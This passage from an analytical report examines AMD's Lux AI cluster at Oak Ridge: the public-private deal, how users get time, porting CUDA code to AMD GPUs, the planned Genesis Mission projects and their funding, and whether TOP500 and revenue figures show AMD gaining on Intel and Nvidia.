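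The term "AI factory" adds a little information about Lux. Nvidia had already popularised it for data centres that produce AI models and their output the way a plant produces goods. AMD says Lux is for training, fine-tuning and deploying large AI models. Deployment is the most distinctive of these uses, and is why Lux has Kubernetes as well as an ordinary job queue. But "AI cluster" would suggest most of this to anyone who works with them. The claim that Lux is the first such factory is also less impressive than it sounds, because it depends on the word "dedicated"; scientists were already training AI models on Frontier.

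"Sovereign" is harder to define. Sellers generally use it for systems that keep a country's data and models under that country's control. Lux is on federal land and OLCF runs it, but its security rules are the same as Frontier's, and Frontier was sold without being called "sovereign". AMD also refers to "domestically built systems that protect national data" in a passage about Discovery's GPUs. It designs its chips in the United States but depends on outside manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, and the same announcement lists reliance on third-party manufacturers as a business risk.

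"Sovereign", in the sense that the government controls the whole machine, would describe Frontier better than Lux. Half of the time on Lux is for paying users, and a company has priority for much of it. AMD used neither term in its summer statement about Lux. It promised researchers an "open, interoperable and high-performance foundation", which is vague but is not a claim about who controls the machine.

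### The case for the model and the case against it

The people who negotiated the deal defend it mainly on speed. Wright said that it would bring new capacity online "faster than ever before", and Su praised its "speed and agility". AI chips now improve every year, so a laboratory that spends three years on a purchase can end up with hardware designed for an earlier generation of models. Lux's GPU was already 17 months old when the machine entered the list, and after another two years of bidding and contracts it would have been badly outdated.

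The DOE official who spoke to Reuters emphasized private capital instead. If companies provide the machines, the department can offer researchers more computing than its budget would otherwise allow. The official expected the deal to be the first of many, and the next day the department announced a similar partnership with Nvidia and Oracle for machines at Argonne. OLCF quotes Streiffer as saying that the laboratories' carefully maintained scientific data, people who know how to apply AI to it, and long experience of running large machines are a good match for such a partnership.

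The case against is not hard to make from the deal's terms, but it has no equally prominent advocate, since nearly everyone who has spoken publicly about the deal is a party to it. A competition shows what rival companies would have charged and offered. Without one, the public has little way of knowing whether AMD's contribution is a fair exchange for its share of the time, particularly while the contribution is secret. Marshall's unanswered question to the department was about this.

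Defenders could reply that taxpayers need less protection when a company is risking its own money. That argument is good only if AMD paid for most of the hardware. The department could settle the point without revealing AMD's chip prices by publishing only the total that each side put in.

The other objection is to AMD's influence over a public facility. AMD formally has a claim only to the paid half, but it also has a role in the other half. In the summer, it invited researchers with funded Genesis Mission projects to bring it their models and data problems, so that it could help identify work that was ready for Lux and build "repeatable success stories". Suppliers have long helped laboratories adapt software, and researchers usually welcome the help. But a supplier that helps choose the showcase projects has a reason to favour those that make its chips look good, so an independent laboratory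 should make the final choice.

Deals like this could also make it harder for competitors to win the next contract. Frontier, Lux and Discovery all use AMD's chips, and every program that scientists tune for one of them makes changing suppliers more expensive. Oak Ridge has changed suppliers before, when it replaced Summit, which had Nvidia GPUs, with Frontier after an open competition.

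## Who can use Lux, and for what

According to the headline of Amir's article, AMD has opened up Lux, which is now "powering everything from nuclear fusion to weather predictions". But OLCF runs the machine, and people outside AMD need an OLCF account to use it.

"Open" can also mean several things. A new supercomputer usually goes through five stages, some of which overlap. The table shows these stages for Lux and for Horizon, a machine at the University of Texas at Austin that opened to early users in the same week (Yarbrough, 2026, *Horizon Opens to Early Users*).

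| Stage | What it means | Lux | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | The hardware is in place and running | Yes | GPUs only; CPUs due in early 2027 |
| Benchmarked | The machine has completed a test such as HPL | Yes, at 220.79 petaflop/s | Yes, at 132 petaflop/s |
| Accepted | The owner has checked that it is as fast and reliable as the contract requires | Unclear | Unclear |
| Open to early users | Selected teams run real programs and report faults | Very likely | Yes |
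| In full production | Everyone with an allocation can use it, with normal rules and support | Unclear | Not yet |

The later stages can take a long time. Frontier led the TOP500 in May 2022, but OLCF did not open it for full user operations until April 2023. Some teams had started earlier on Crusher, a small test system with the same hardware. OLCF's *Crusher Quick-Start Guide* describes it as an early-access testbed for OLCF staff and for teams from two programmes that were preparing software for Frontier.

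Lux is very likely open to some outside users, though OLCF has not used a phrase as clear as "early users" for it. In July, ORNL wrote that installation was under way. OLCF's Lux page used to say that the facility "will operate" the machine, but now uses the present tense. OLCF has also published a full user guide with chapters on the job queues, sharing nodes and checking how much of an allocation is left, which would be unnecessary if only staff could log in. OLCF's page doesn't name any outside users or say that Lux has passed its acceptance tests.

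Horizon has 4,000 Nvidia GPUs, about as many as Lux, and ranks 24th. Its owners list 80 exaflop/s in FP4, twice Lux's figure, but that comes to 20 petaflop/s per GPU, which is Nvidia's rating with structured sparsity. Without sparsity, the two machines are about equal in FP4, and Lux is two thirds faster on HPL. The National Science Foundation paid for Horizon for academic research, while Lux has no share set aside for academics in general.

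### Two ways to get time

The equal split of Lux's time between the Genesis Mission and paying users is unusual for Oak Ridge. On Frontier, scientists can win large amounts of free computing time through INCITE, an annual peer-reviewed competition. OLCF's description of Lux doesn't mention INCITE, so a university group that has no Genesis award and can't pay has no obvious way to get time on it.

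#### Through the Genesis Mission

Genesis projects come from a call for proposals that the Department of Energy held in 2026. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, leads the mission. He said the call drew over 5,000 proposals, about two and a half times as many as the department's next largest call, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

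The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) announced the first 278 winners, from all 50 states, on 22 July. TechNews' *美國能源部 Genesis Mission 首批獲選 278 項計畫出爐，AI 加速能源與國安科研突破* (2026) (roughly, "First 278 Genesis Mission projects selected") reports that national laboratories lead 87 of the projects and universities lead 168. That leaves 23 for companies and others. In October the department added 18 more and gave the first-year total as 297, one more than the two announcements add up to. Fewer than 6 percent of the proposals succeeded.

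AMD describes Lux as a machine for "funded projects", so these 297 teams are presumably the main candidates for the Genesis half. But an award is not the same as computing time, and OLCF doesn't explain on its Lux page how a winning team requests node-hours, or who allocates them if the teams together want more than are available.

The Genesis projects could easily use more time than their half of Lux provides, which is 1.75 million node-hours a year. An equal split among all 297 would give each about 5,900 node-hours, enough to keep five or six GPUs busy all year or the whole machine busy for half a day. That is plenty for adapting an existing AI model to a new task but far too little for training a very large one from scratch. Many projects may not need Lux at all, so the actual shares will probably be very uneven.

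#### By paying

A paid project can start in any month and run for six months to five years. The time is for proprietary work, whose results the customer may keep secret. Customers apply by contacting OLCF, whose staff guide them through the process. OLCF mentions no scientific competition for this half.

The minimum purchase is 175,000 node-hours per six months. OLCF's examples are 400 nodes for 18 days, spread over the period, or about 40 nodes running continuously. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, the minimum would cost $2.8 million. The minimum is a fifth of the paid time available in six months, so Lux can serve at most five such customers at once, and fewer after AMD takes its share.

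Lux customers can save up their hours and use them on thousands of GPUs at once, which is hard to arrange elsewhere at short notice. OLCF goes further, advertising that no other system offers GPUs on a large scale "without requiring a long-term, reserved commitment". That is an exaggeration, because commercial clouds rent GPUs by the hour and Lux's minimum of 175,000 node-hours is a sizeable commitment.

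Lux's security controls allow software and data under ordinary export restrictions, but not yet protected health information or weapons-related material under the stricter ITAR rules. OLCF plans to add support for both. Until then, a hospital could not train a model on Lux using identifiable patient records.

### Running Nvidia code on AMD's chips

Much of the world's GPU software uses CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which is only for Nvidia's chips. AMD's counterpart is ROCm. Moving a program from one to the other can take anywhere from a few minutes to many months.

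Running existing code on AMD GPUs is easiest for people who use PyTorch, the most popular software library for building AI models. AMD's *Quick-Start Guide*, written for users of a research cluster, shows how to install a version of PyTorch made for ROCm. That version keeps Nvidia's terms, so a script that sends data to a device named "cuda" will send it to an AMD GPU without changes.

Scientists who write their own GPU code have to translate it into HIP, AMD's programming language, which closely resembles CUDA. For example, the CUDA command for reserving GPU memory, cudaMalloc, becomes hipMalloc in HIP. AMD's conversion tools do most of this renaming automatically. Scientists also have to replace Nvidia's libraries. Programs that use NCCL to move data between Nvidia GPUs can switch to RCCL, which has almost the same commands.

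The programmer then compiles the program for a particular chip. AMD lists separate compiler options for the different generations of Instinct GPU in its cluster, since code compiled for one may not run on another. Even programs that already run on Frontier must be recompiled for Lux, which has newer GPUs.

Code that relies on the inner workings of Nvidia's chips is much harder to move. Nvidia's GPUs run threads (the small parallel tasks that make up a program) in groups of 32, while Instinct GPUs use groups of 64. Suppose a CUDA program adds up 64 numbers by having two groups of 32 threads each produce a subtotal. On an Instinct GPU, the same 64 threads form a single group, and a program still written for two subtotals may count some numbers twice or leave them out. It can compile and run without an error message and still give the wrong answer. Users therefore have to check the new machine's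 results against the old machine's before they trust it.

OLCF's guide for Lux covers HIP, RCCL and OpenMP, which lets programmers mark the loops that should run on the GPU. It has no chapters on OpenACC or SYCL, two other ways to program GPUs that Frontier's guide covers. Scientists whose programs depend on either may have more work to do, although the guide is new and OLCF may not have written those chapters yet.

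### The first projects

OLCF and AMD don't name any project that is running on Lux. The closest thing to a list is ORNL's description of the nine Genesis projects its scientists lead. It dates from the summer, so it describes only plans, and ORNL doesn't specify which projects will use Lux. ORNL is also taking part in 32 projects led elsewhere.

Several of the nine could use a surrogate model, which is an AI model trained to imitate a slow simulation. Suppose an engineer wants to compare 10,000 designs, and each takes 10 node-hours to simulate. Simulating all of them would take 100,000 node-hours, about 17 times an equal share of Lux's Genesis half. Instead, the engineer could simulate 500 designs, train a surrogate on the results, use it to estimate the other 9,500 in minutes, and then simulate the 20 that look best. The simulations would take 5,200 node-hours, leaving about 700 of an equal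 share for training. The final simulations are essential because a surrogate can be badly wrong about designs unlike those it was trained on.

#### Fusion

Kate Borowiec leads a project on the design of fusion power plants. A fusion plant has to confine an extremely hot gas, collect its heat and produce some of its own fuel. Robots have to do the repairs because the reaction makes the inside of the machine radioactive. These requirements affect one another. For instance, moving a magnet to make room for a robot arm changes the magnetic field that confines the gas. The team plans an AI platform that combines high-performance computing tools with the design of the robots. A surrogate model would suit the task of comparing many complete designs, and Lux could run the simulations and train the model.

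Ying Yang's project is about the metal such a plant needs. Fusion releases fast neutrons that knock atoms out of place, which makes ordinary steel brittle over time. Yang's team wants to link how an alloy is made to its microstructure (the size and arrangement of its crystals) and its performance in a reactor. Testing every candidate in a laboratory would take far too long, so even a moderately accurate AI model would be valuable for narrowing the choice. Experiments would still have to confirm its suggestions.

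#### Water and weather

None of the nine projects is about tomorrow's weather, despite Amir's headline. The closest is Dali Wang's, which is meant to forecast water supply, streamflow and river temperatures weeks to years ahead in the region of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. The company needs water for its hydroelectric dams and for cooling other power plants, which may have to cut their output when a river is too warm. Forecasts that far ahead are uncertain, so forecasters usually run a model many times from slightly different starting points and look at the spread of the results. A fast AI model makes it practical to do this hundreds of times.

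Dan Lu's team is building a foundation model (a large AI model that others can adapt to many tasks) to predict surface water and groundwater across the continental United States. This project probably suits Lux better than most of the nine projects do, since training a model on data for such a large area takes a lot of memory and many GPUs. Benjamin Sulman's project models the chemistry and biology of soil, where many processes are hard to measure.

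There are nearly 300 Genesis projects, so another may well deal with ordinary weather. Scientists have already used Oak Ridge's Frontier to train an AI weather model that produces faster and more precise forecasts, according to OLCF's *November 2025* (2025), a list of research highlights.

#### The other four

Stephen DeWitt leads work on Pipit, which ORNL calls a "foundation model factory". It would produce custom AI models of materials and manufacturing for American companies. Lux's GPUs are best at training one large model after another, so Pipit has one of the strongest cases for using Lux.

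Xin Gu's project would use AI to help find rare earth elements, which manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic devices. The amount of computing it needs depends on how much geological data the team has, and ORNL gives no figure.

Mariam Kiran's team is working on laboratories in which AI agents choose and run experiments. Its task is to manage the network traffic between agents and instruments at different institutions. An experiment in progress can't wait for a job queue, so the team could make good use of Lux's permanent services.

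Prasanna Date's project has the weakest connection to Lux. It aims to match the accuracy of conventional AI with far less energy through neuromorphic computing, in which chips imitate how nerve cells send signals. Lux could run the conventional AI for comparison, but the main work belongs on other hardware.

ORNL describes all nine as tests of whether AI speeds up research, and expects the teams to work out what doing the same on a larger scale would take. Some teams should therefore find that AI doesn't help much, and the programme's results would be hard to believe if it reported only successes.

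### Results from Frontier

AMD had no results from Lux to show in its summer statement, so it gave two examples from Frontier. In one, scientists are studying materials for producing tritium, a form of hydrogen that most planned fusion plants would use as fuel. Tritium decays quickly and hardly exists in nature, so a plant would have to make its own from lithium. AMD said this work is under way but reported no findings from it.

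In the other example, researchers are using Frontier to cut the analysis of plant images from 168 hours to less than a minute. Scientists photograph plants repeatedly to see how different varieties grow or cope with drought, and they collect images faster than people can study them. When the analysis takes a week, the plant can change before anyone knows what the image showed.

AMD doesn't name the study behind this figure or the computer that took 168 hours. Without knowing the computer, it's hard to tell how much of the speedup, a factor of more than 10,000, came from better software. Frontier has more than 9,000 nodes, so if the original analysis ran on one similar node, dividing the images evenly among all of Frontier's would cut the time to about a minute with no new method. If it ran on a large machine, almost all of the gain must have come from better software, perhaps a trained model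 in place of a slow calculation.

The difference affects what Lux's users can expect. Lux has about 500 nodes, so 168 hours of single-node work would take about 20 minutes if spread across all of them at the same speed per node. A gain from better software would carry over almost completely. AMD presents the example only as the kind of work Lux will be able to do.

### What the Genesis Mission is

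President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within ten years, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The target is precise, but there is no standard way to measure scientific productivity. A count of papers, for example, would rise if AI merely made them easier to write.

The mission's main product is supposed to be a shared platform, which the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* describes as a single system connecting supercomputers, experimental facilities, data and production. A materials scientist might use it to simulate a new alloy on Frontier, train a model on Lux, send the most promising recipe to an automated laboratory, and feed the measurements back into the model. ORNL lists Lux as one of four core systems, alongside Discovery, the automated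 laboratories and the American Science Cloud, a network through which the national laboratories share data and computing.

Outside organisations take part through a consortium that the department created in May. By July it had more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). One member, Microsoft, promised $60 million, of which $40 million is credit for computing and AI on its Azure cloud over three years. At $2 per GPU-hour, the credit would buy nearly half as much GPU time each year as the Genesis half of Lux provides, so Lux is an important source of computing for the mission but far from the only one.

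### The $5 billion

At a summit in July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to expand the mission. This is the figure usually cited for the mission's funding, but it can't be treated as an annual budget, because the spending may be spread over several years and other agencies are involved.

The department has offered researchers much less. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, lists $320 million in awards for developing the platform and $294 million for the call that produced the project teams. The total is $614 million, about an eighth of $5 billion.

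If the department spends the whole $294 million on the 297 projects, the average award will be about $1 million. An equal share of Lux would be worth about $94,000 a year at $2 per GPU-hour. For a typical team, computing time on Lux is a useful addition to the award, but most of the cost will be salaries and experiments.

### Is the money new?

Zhang interviewed Gil in November about reports that his office was diverting research funds to the Genesis Mission. Gil rejected them.

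Scientists might worry because, according to IFP's analysis, most of the $614 million comes from the department's regular budget. Some of it previously paid for work under the Office of Science, which funds much of American physics and has about $8 billion a year. Some comes from money that the laboratories can spend on research they choose. Congress provided new money in 2025 through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency. Even if all of that went into the Genesis awards, at least $349 million, or more than half, would have to come from existing budgets. Trump did not directly request money for the mission in his 2027 budget proposal.

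This doesn't prove that other research lost funding. If the department gave an existing AI project the Genesis name and kept its funding the same, nobody lost anything, but a physicist whose grant ended to pay for a new AI project would have a real complaint. The mission's total is the same in both cases, so it can't show which one happened. Comparing the department's spending on research outside Genesis, field by field, before and after the launch would provide much better evidence.

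The complaint also concerns $349 million, which is only about 4 percent of the Office of Science's annual spending. A cut of that size would be easy to absorb if it were spread evenly, but very painful if it fell on a few small fields.

In June, Gil told Axios that the Genesis mission would last only if Congress increased its funding for scientific research and passed a bipartisan law to make the mission permanent. More funding would make the choice between Genesis and other research easier, but Gil's office would still have to choose within whatever budget Congress approves.

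The criticism that Genesis diverts resources from other research applies less to computing time on Lux. The machine added to Oak Ridge's capacity, so giving half of it to Genesis took no node-hours away from scientists on Frontier. But its electricity and staff cost money every year, and the department has not published how much of that comes from funds that used to pay for other research.

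## Does the list show AMD gaining on its rivals?

In June, AMD announced its TOP500 results under a title that ended "Advancing Global HPC and AI Leadership". Roach's November headline doesn't go that far, but a reader could easily draw the same conclusion from it. The argument would run like this:

1. AMD's share of the listed systems is rising.
2. The list represents high-end computing.
3. The number of systems with a company's chips tracks the computing power that customers buy from it.
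4. So AMD is gaining in high-end computing, including AI.

AMD's share of the listed systems has risen to about 40 percent, so other companies' shares must have fallen. But AMD has a different rival in each market, Intel in CPUs and Nvidia in GPUs.

### AMD against Intel

AMD's gains have come from Intel. By 东方财富网's count, 28 machines dropped off the list in November, after an average of 5.4 years on it. Twenty-four of them had no accelerators, and most used Intel processors released between 2017 and 2019. All five of the new machines without accelerators use AMD CPUs. The seven new machines with Intel CPUs all have GPUs, so none of the new owners chose Intel CPUs for the main calculations. Eleven of the new machines use AMD's Turin CPUs, while one uses Granite Rapids, Intel's nearest equivalent.

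AMD leads Intel by 13 new machines to 7, but the numbers are so small that the two companies would have tied at ten if three of AMD's buyers had chosen Intel.

Intel's decline may also reflect a change in who submits results. Of the 28 machines that dropped off the list, 17 were industrial and 14 were in China (some were both). Since November 2021, the number of Chinese machines on the list has fallen from 173 to 18, and the number of industrial machines from 258 to 146. The companies behind them presumably still buy servers but no longer submit results. If they had replaced their old Intel clusters with new ones and submitted the results, Intel's share would be higher.

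AMD's sales have also grown among customers who never submit systems to the list. Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, reports that the company's server sales to cloud providers and to other businesses both more than doubled in a year. Morgan (2026), in *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully*, writes that AMD has passed Intel in CPUs, and puts Intel, AMD and the makers of Arm-based chips at about a third of the market each. Intel is losing customers to AMD, though perhaps more slowly than the list suggests.

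### AMD against Nvidia

Nvidia's GPUs are spreading through the list about as fast as AMD's. The table combines figures from GuruFocus's *Nvidia Powers Half of Top Supercomputers; AMD Leads in CPU Cores* (2025) with June 2026 counts from NVIDIA, TOP500 and ServerNews.

| Edition | Machines with accelerators | With Nvidia GPUs | With AMD GPUs | AMD's share of accelerated machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
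| June 2024 | – | 172 | 14 | – |
| June 2025 | 234 | 201 | 26 | 11.1% |
| June 2026 | 275 | 238 | 32 | 11.6% |

AMD gained on Nvidia between June 2024 and June 2025, when it nearly doubled its number of GPU machines. In the following year it added only six, while Nvidia added 37. AMD did worse in the November edition, where 20 of the 23 new machines with accelerators have Nvidia's GPUs and at most two, including Lux, have AMD's.

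AMD does much better when compared by speed, because its GPUs are in several of the largest machines. In November 2025, it had more than a third of accelerated capacity by peak speed, and Nvidia had about half. GuruFocus notes that AMD led in total GPU cores in June 2025 because of El Capitan, but AMD and Nvidia define a core differently, so that lead is hard to interpret.

In June 2026, Morgan went further and described the two companies as "neck and neck" in supercomputing. But he leaves out cloud and telecom companies and counts only the machines that are new to each edition. June's new machines included HPC7, an AMD machine that reaches 571.5 petaflop/s, so AMD had an unusually good half-year by this measure.

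Nvidia is ahead of AMD in total performance on the November list. The seven big AMD machines discussed earlier reach a combined 5.02 exaflop/s. Excluding them, LineShine, Aurora and Fugaku leaves 10.9 exaflop/s of the list's total. If the 207 other machines without accelerators average 10 petaflop/s each, and AMD's roughly 27 smaller GPU machines average 20, Nvidia's machines have roughly 8.3 exaflop/s, about one and a half times AMD's 5.6. Both averages are guesses, but AMD would draw level only if they were far too low.

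The gap is wider among November's new machines. HANGANG and Lux together supply more than half of the new machines' combined speed of about 1 exaflop/s, and the other 26 average about 17 petaflop/s. If the 19 of those with Nvidia GPUs match that average, Nvidia's machines supply about two thirds of the new speed and Lux 22 percent. AMD was level in June because a single customer, Eni, had put HPC7 on that list, and it fell far behind in November.

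### Why so few machines were new

Only 27 machines were new in November, the fewest in the list's 33 years. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, attributes this to AI data centres "soaking up" new hardware. 翁 similarly reports that the list's organisers believe growth has moved to AI factories and from "capability" to "capacity" systems. A capability system is for problems big enough to need the whole machine, while a capacity system runs many smaller jobs at once.

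The explanation combines two claims. The first is that AI companies are outbidding laboratories for chips and memory, so fewer scientific machines get built. The second is that companies that don't submit results are building plenty of large machines. Both could be true, but only the second would make the list less representative.

AI can't explain most of the long decline in new machines, though. 东方财富网 counts 133 in June 2018 and 153 in November 2018, but only 39 in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the present AI boom. Fewer submissions from Chinese and industrial owners probably account for much of that drop.

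AI is a more plausible cause of the latest fall, from 43 new machines in June to 28 in November by the same count, but there are other possible causes. National laboratories replace their machines in waves. The Next Platform found that the 45 new machines in November 2025 added 1.48 exaflop/s of peak speed, while those a year earlier added nearly three times as much because several American laboratories were changing systems. Some buyers may also be waiting for chips that AMD and Nvidia have only just begun to ship.

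Morgan mostly blames budgets. He notes that the list's total performance no longer doubles every two years, and calls this "a budgetary thing much more than it is a technology thing". The total grew by about 30 percent in the year to November, and LineShine accounted for nearly half of that growth. Budgets and the AI boom may be the same problem, since a laboratory with a fixed budget can buy fewer GPUs when AI companies drive up the price.

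### The machines that are missing

Some companies list their AI machines, such as Microsoft with Eagle and SoftBank with CHIE-4, but most don't. Only two of November's 28 new machines are industrial. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes running HPL as a distraction for the owners of private clusters. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, a week of tuning and test runs on 100,000 GPUs would use about $34 million of computing time. Competitors could also estimate the cluster's size from a published result. According to The Next Platform, some owners run the test while checking a new machine but don't submit the result.

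The newest AI clusters might also do very badly on the TOP500 benchmark. Nvidia's B300 is rated at only 1.3 teraflop/s in FP64, so 100,000 of them would have a native peak of 130 petaflop/s, while Lux reached 220.79 petaflop/s with about 4,000 GPUs. In FP8, which matters more to the cluster's owner, the B300 cluster would be more than 20 times as fast as Lux.

Many Chinese machines are missing for a different reason. According to TechSpot (2026), China stopped submitting its most capable systems in 2023, as relations with the United States worsened. Morgan knows of two unlisted Chinese machines with peaks above an exaflop/s, OceanLight in Qingdao at about 1.5 and Tianhe-3A in Guangzhou at 2.05. He strongly suspects there are more.

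If those two machines reached 70 percent of their peak on HPL, they would rank third and fifth. They would add about 2.5 exaflop/s to the list's total, which would lower the share of AMD's seven big machines from nearly 26 percent to 23 percent. AMD's share of systems would hardly change, since two machines are 0.4 percent of the list. LineShine did not appear on the list until June, so the world's fastest computer could be missing from it.

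The list is still a good sample of publicly funded scientific machines outside China. Of November's 28 new machines, 12 belong to research institutions, 12 to universities and two to governments. These owners have good reason to submit their machines because a high rank helps justify the money they spent.

### The list beside the world's AI chips

The list doesn't include all AI computing. 翁 cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has deployed AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, a 2022 Nvidia GPU that analysts often use as a unit. Five American cloud companies held about 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025.

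Comparing these chips with the list requires a common number format, FP64. An H100 is rated at 67 teraflop/s for FP64 matrix arithmetic. If all 15 million H100 equivalents were real H100s running at 70 percent of their peak, as Lux did, they would reach about 700 exaflop/s on HPL, or 36 times the combined speed of the whole list. That estimate is too high, possibly by several times, because equivalents are counted by AI performance, and many of the real chips are newer ones with much less FP64 speed for the same AI speed.

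FP8 gives a fairer comparison because AI companies use it. An H100 does about 1.98 petaflop/s in FP8 without sparsity, so Lux, at 20 exaflop/s, is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. El Capitan has about 45,000 MI300A chips, each almost exactly as fast as an H100 in FP8.

| | H100-equivalents in FP8 |
|---|---|
| Lux | 10,000 |
| El Capitan | 45,000 |
| The whole TOP500, if it had Lux's ratio of FP8 to HPL speed | 900,000 |
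| Average for each of the five cloud companies | 2,100,000 |
| All deployed AI chips | more than 15,000,000 |

The figure for the whole list is probably too high, since LineShine, Fugaku and about 200 other machines have no accelerators. Even so, it comes to only 6 percent of the world's AI computing. The average cloud company has more than twice as much AI computing as all 500 machines put together, and about 210 times as much as Lux. (A cloud company's chips are spread over many data centres, so this is not the size of any single cluster.)

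The gap is also likely to widen. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of AI computing added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while the list's total speed rose only 4.4 percent between June and November.

A small sample can be reliable if it is random, as in a good election poll, but the listed machines come mostly from laboratories and universities. Those customers care about FP64, and they chose the machines that are AMD's biggest successes on the list partly for that reason. Their preferences are a poor guide to which chips Meta or OpenAI will buy.

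Lux uses the same MI355X that AMD sells to AI companies. A successful HPL run on about 4,000 of them is useful evidence that the chips and their network work at that scale. It may help AMD win AI customers later, but it doesn't show how many AMD has already won.

### Counting systems as a measure of purchases

Even among the listed machines, the number of systems is a poor guide to computing power. A machine needed 22.74 petaflop/s to make the top hundred in November, and none of the 400 ranked below can be faster than that, so El Capitan is faster than any 79 of them combined. It is also nearly twice as fast as all of November's new machines combined. HPC7 alone is faster than the combined 26 new machines other than HANGANG and Lux, which total about 440 petaflop/s.

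AMD's share of systems understates how much its largest customers bought, but overstates its part in the many machines that pair its CPUs with Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia earns much more from those machines than AMD does. As an illustration, suppose a server has two AMD CPUs at $10,000 each and eight Nvidia GPUs at $35,000 each. AMD would get $20,000 and Nvidia $280,000, yet a machine made of these servers would add one to AMD's total.

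Counting systems also makes the list slow to reflect new purchases. Machines that leave the list have been on it for more than five years on average, so buyers probably chose many of the remaining ones in 2021 or 2022. At November's rate of 27 new machines per edition, replacing all 500 would take more than nine years.

This delay hides some of AMD's progress, but it hides more of Nvidia's. AMD has 46 percent of the new machines by 东方财富网's count but only 40 percent of the whole list, so its share of the list should keep rising for some time even if it doesn't win a larger share of new orders. Nvidia's GPUs were in just under 48 percent of the listed machines in June, and they are in 71 percent of November's new ones.

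### What customers are paying for

Revenue measures what customers buy more directly, and it includes customers who never submit an HPL result. 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026), a Chinese report on AMD's results, gives data-centre revenue of $8.546 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That was a record, up 97 percent from a year earlier.

Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion on 17 November. Data centres supplied about 93 percent of it, or $108 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia's data centre revenue in an average week was nearly as much as AMD's in three months. AMD's figure also includes its server CPUs, so the gap in AI chips alone is larger.

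AMD's data-centre business has kept pace with Nvidia, which doubled its revenue in a year. That is impressive, but AMD is not gaining on Nvidia. For every $100 of Nvidia's total revenue, AMD's data-centre business took in about $7.60 a year ago and $7.40 now. The two companies' quarters end about a month apart, so a difference that small is not meaningful. Morgan similarly wrote in August that AMD might not be taking any of Nvidia's share in AI systems but was capturing its proportional part of a growing market.

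Revenue may understate AMD's share of the computing power, because its chips often cost less for the same work. If AMD's launch claim of up to 40 percent more AI throughput per dollar held for everything it sells to data centres, its share of the two companies' combined total would rise from about 7 percent by revenue to about 10 percent by computing power, still far below 40 percent.

#### AMD's orders for 2027

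AMD's orders are the best argument for its position in AI. It began shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter, mostly in Helios, a rack of GPUs, CPUs and networking that AMD sells as one product. Kovar reports that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle have their first Helios racks running, and that customers plan roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD data-centre deployments in 2027.

LineShine, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora together draw about 135 megawatts, according to the figures in Компьютерное Обозрение's *Ефект плато в ексафлопсну еру* (2026). AMD's planned deployments for a single year would draw three gigawatts, about 22 times as much, and probably very little of that computing will ever appear on the TOP500.

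AMD's forecasts have risen along with the orders. In August, chief executive Lisa Su expected EPYC CPU revenue to grow by more than 70 percent in 2027. By November, the company thought server CPU revenue might double and total revenue would grow by more than 80 percent, according to 东方财富网's report on the call with analysts, *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). For the fourth quarter of 2026, AMD forecasts total revenue of about $17 billion, $3.6 billion more than in the third. Even if the whole increase came from data centres, data-centre revenue would reach only about $12 billion, or a ninth of Nvidia's latest quarter.

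Orders are weaker evidence than sales because the customers still need buildings, electricity and financing. When an analyst asked Su about this, she said AMD knows which data centres the GPUs are going to. AMD has also given some customers warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a set price. The warrants are in effect a discount, so these orders are less convincing evidence that the customers prefer AMD's product.

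OpenAI chose AMD's EPYC processors as the host CPUs for its first custom accelerators. This helps AMD's CPU business, but the accelerators will do work that OpenAI might otherwise have given to AMD's or Nvidia's GPUs.

Morgan is nonetheless optimistic about AMD's long-term prospects. He points out that AMD caught Intel, which was also hard. He thinks Helios matches Nvidia's rack systems in late 2026, and that AMD is willing and able to win the price war that will follow. He expects the AI market to end up split about evenly between AMD, Nvidia and the custom chips that large customers design for themselves. The forecast is reasonable, but AMD took many years to pass Intel and did so while Intel was struggling, whereas Nvidia has just doubled its revenue.

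### How far the argument holds

In scientific computing, the list shows AMD gaining on its rivals in CPUs, but not in GPUs over the past year. Its CPUs are overtaking Intel's among the laboratories and universities that submit results, and its server sales show the same trend elsewhere. AMD supplies some of the fastest scientific machines, but its share of accelerated systems has barely moved since June 2025, and most owners of new systems on the November list chose Nvidia.

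That could change with the MI430X, the GPU for Discovery. AMD projects that it will deliver more than 200 teraflop/s of native FP64, compared with 163.4 for the MI300X and 33 for Nvidia's Rubin. Laboratories that distrust emulated FP64 will have a strong reason to choose it. A few large orders would put AMD ahead of Nvidia in total listed speed, though not in the number of systems.

The list doesn't show whether AMD is gaining in AI, because it contains so little of the world's AI computing and ranks machines by a kind of arithmetic that AI hardly uses. Similarly, experts told Reuters that LineShine's first place may be better evidence of Beijing's wish for self-sufficiency than of China's position in AI (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, 2026). AMD may well gain on Nvidia in 2027, but the evidence would be in the two companies' revenue. Even if AMD's data-centre sales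 more than double, as Su expects, it will gain only if Nvidia's grow more slowly.
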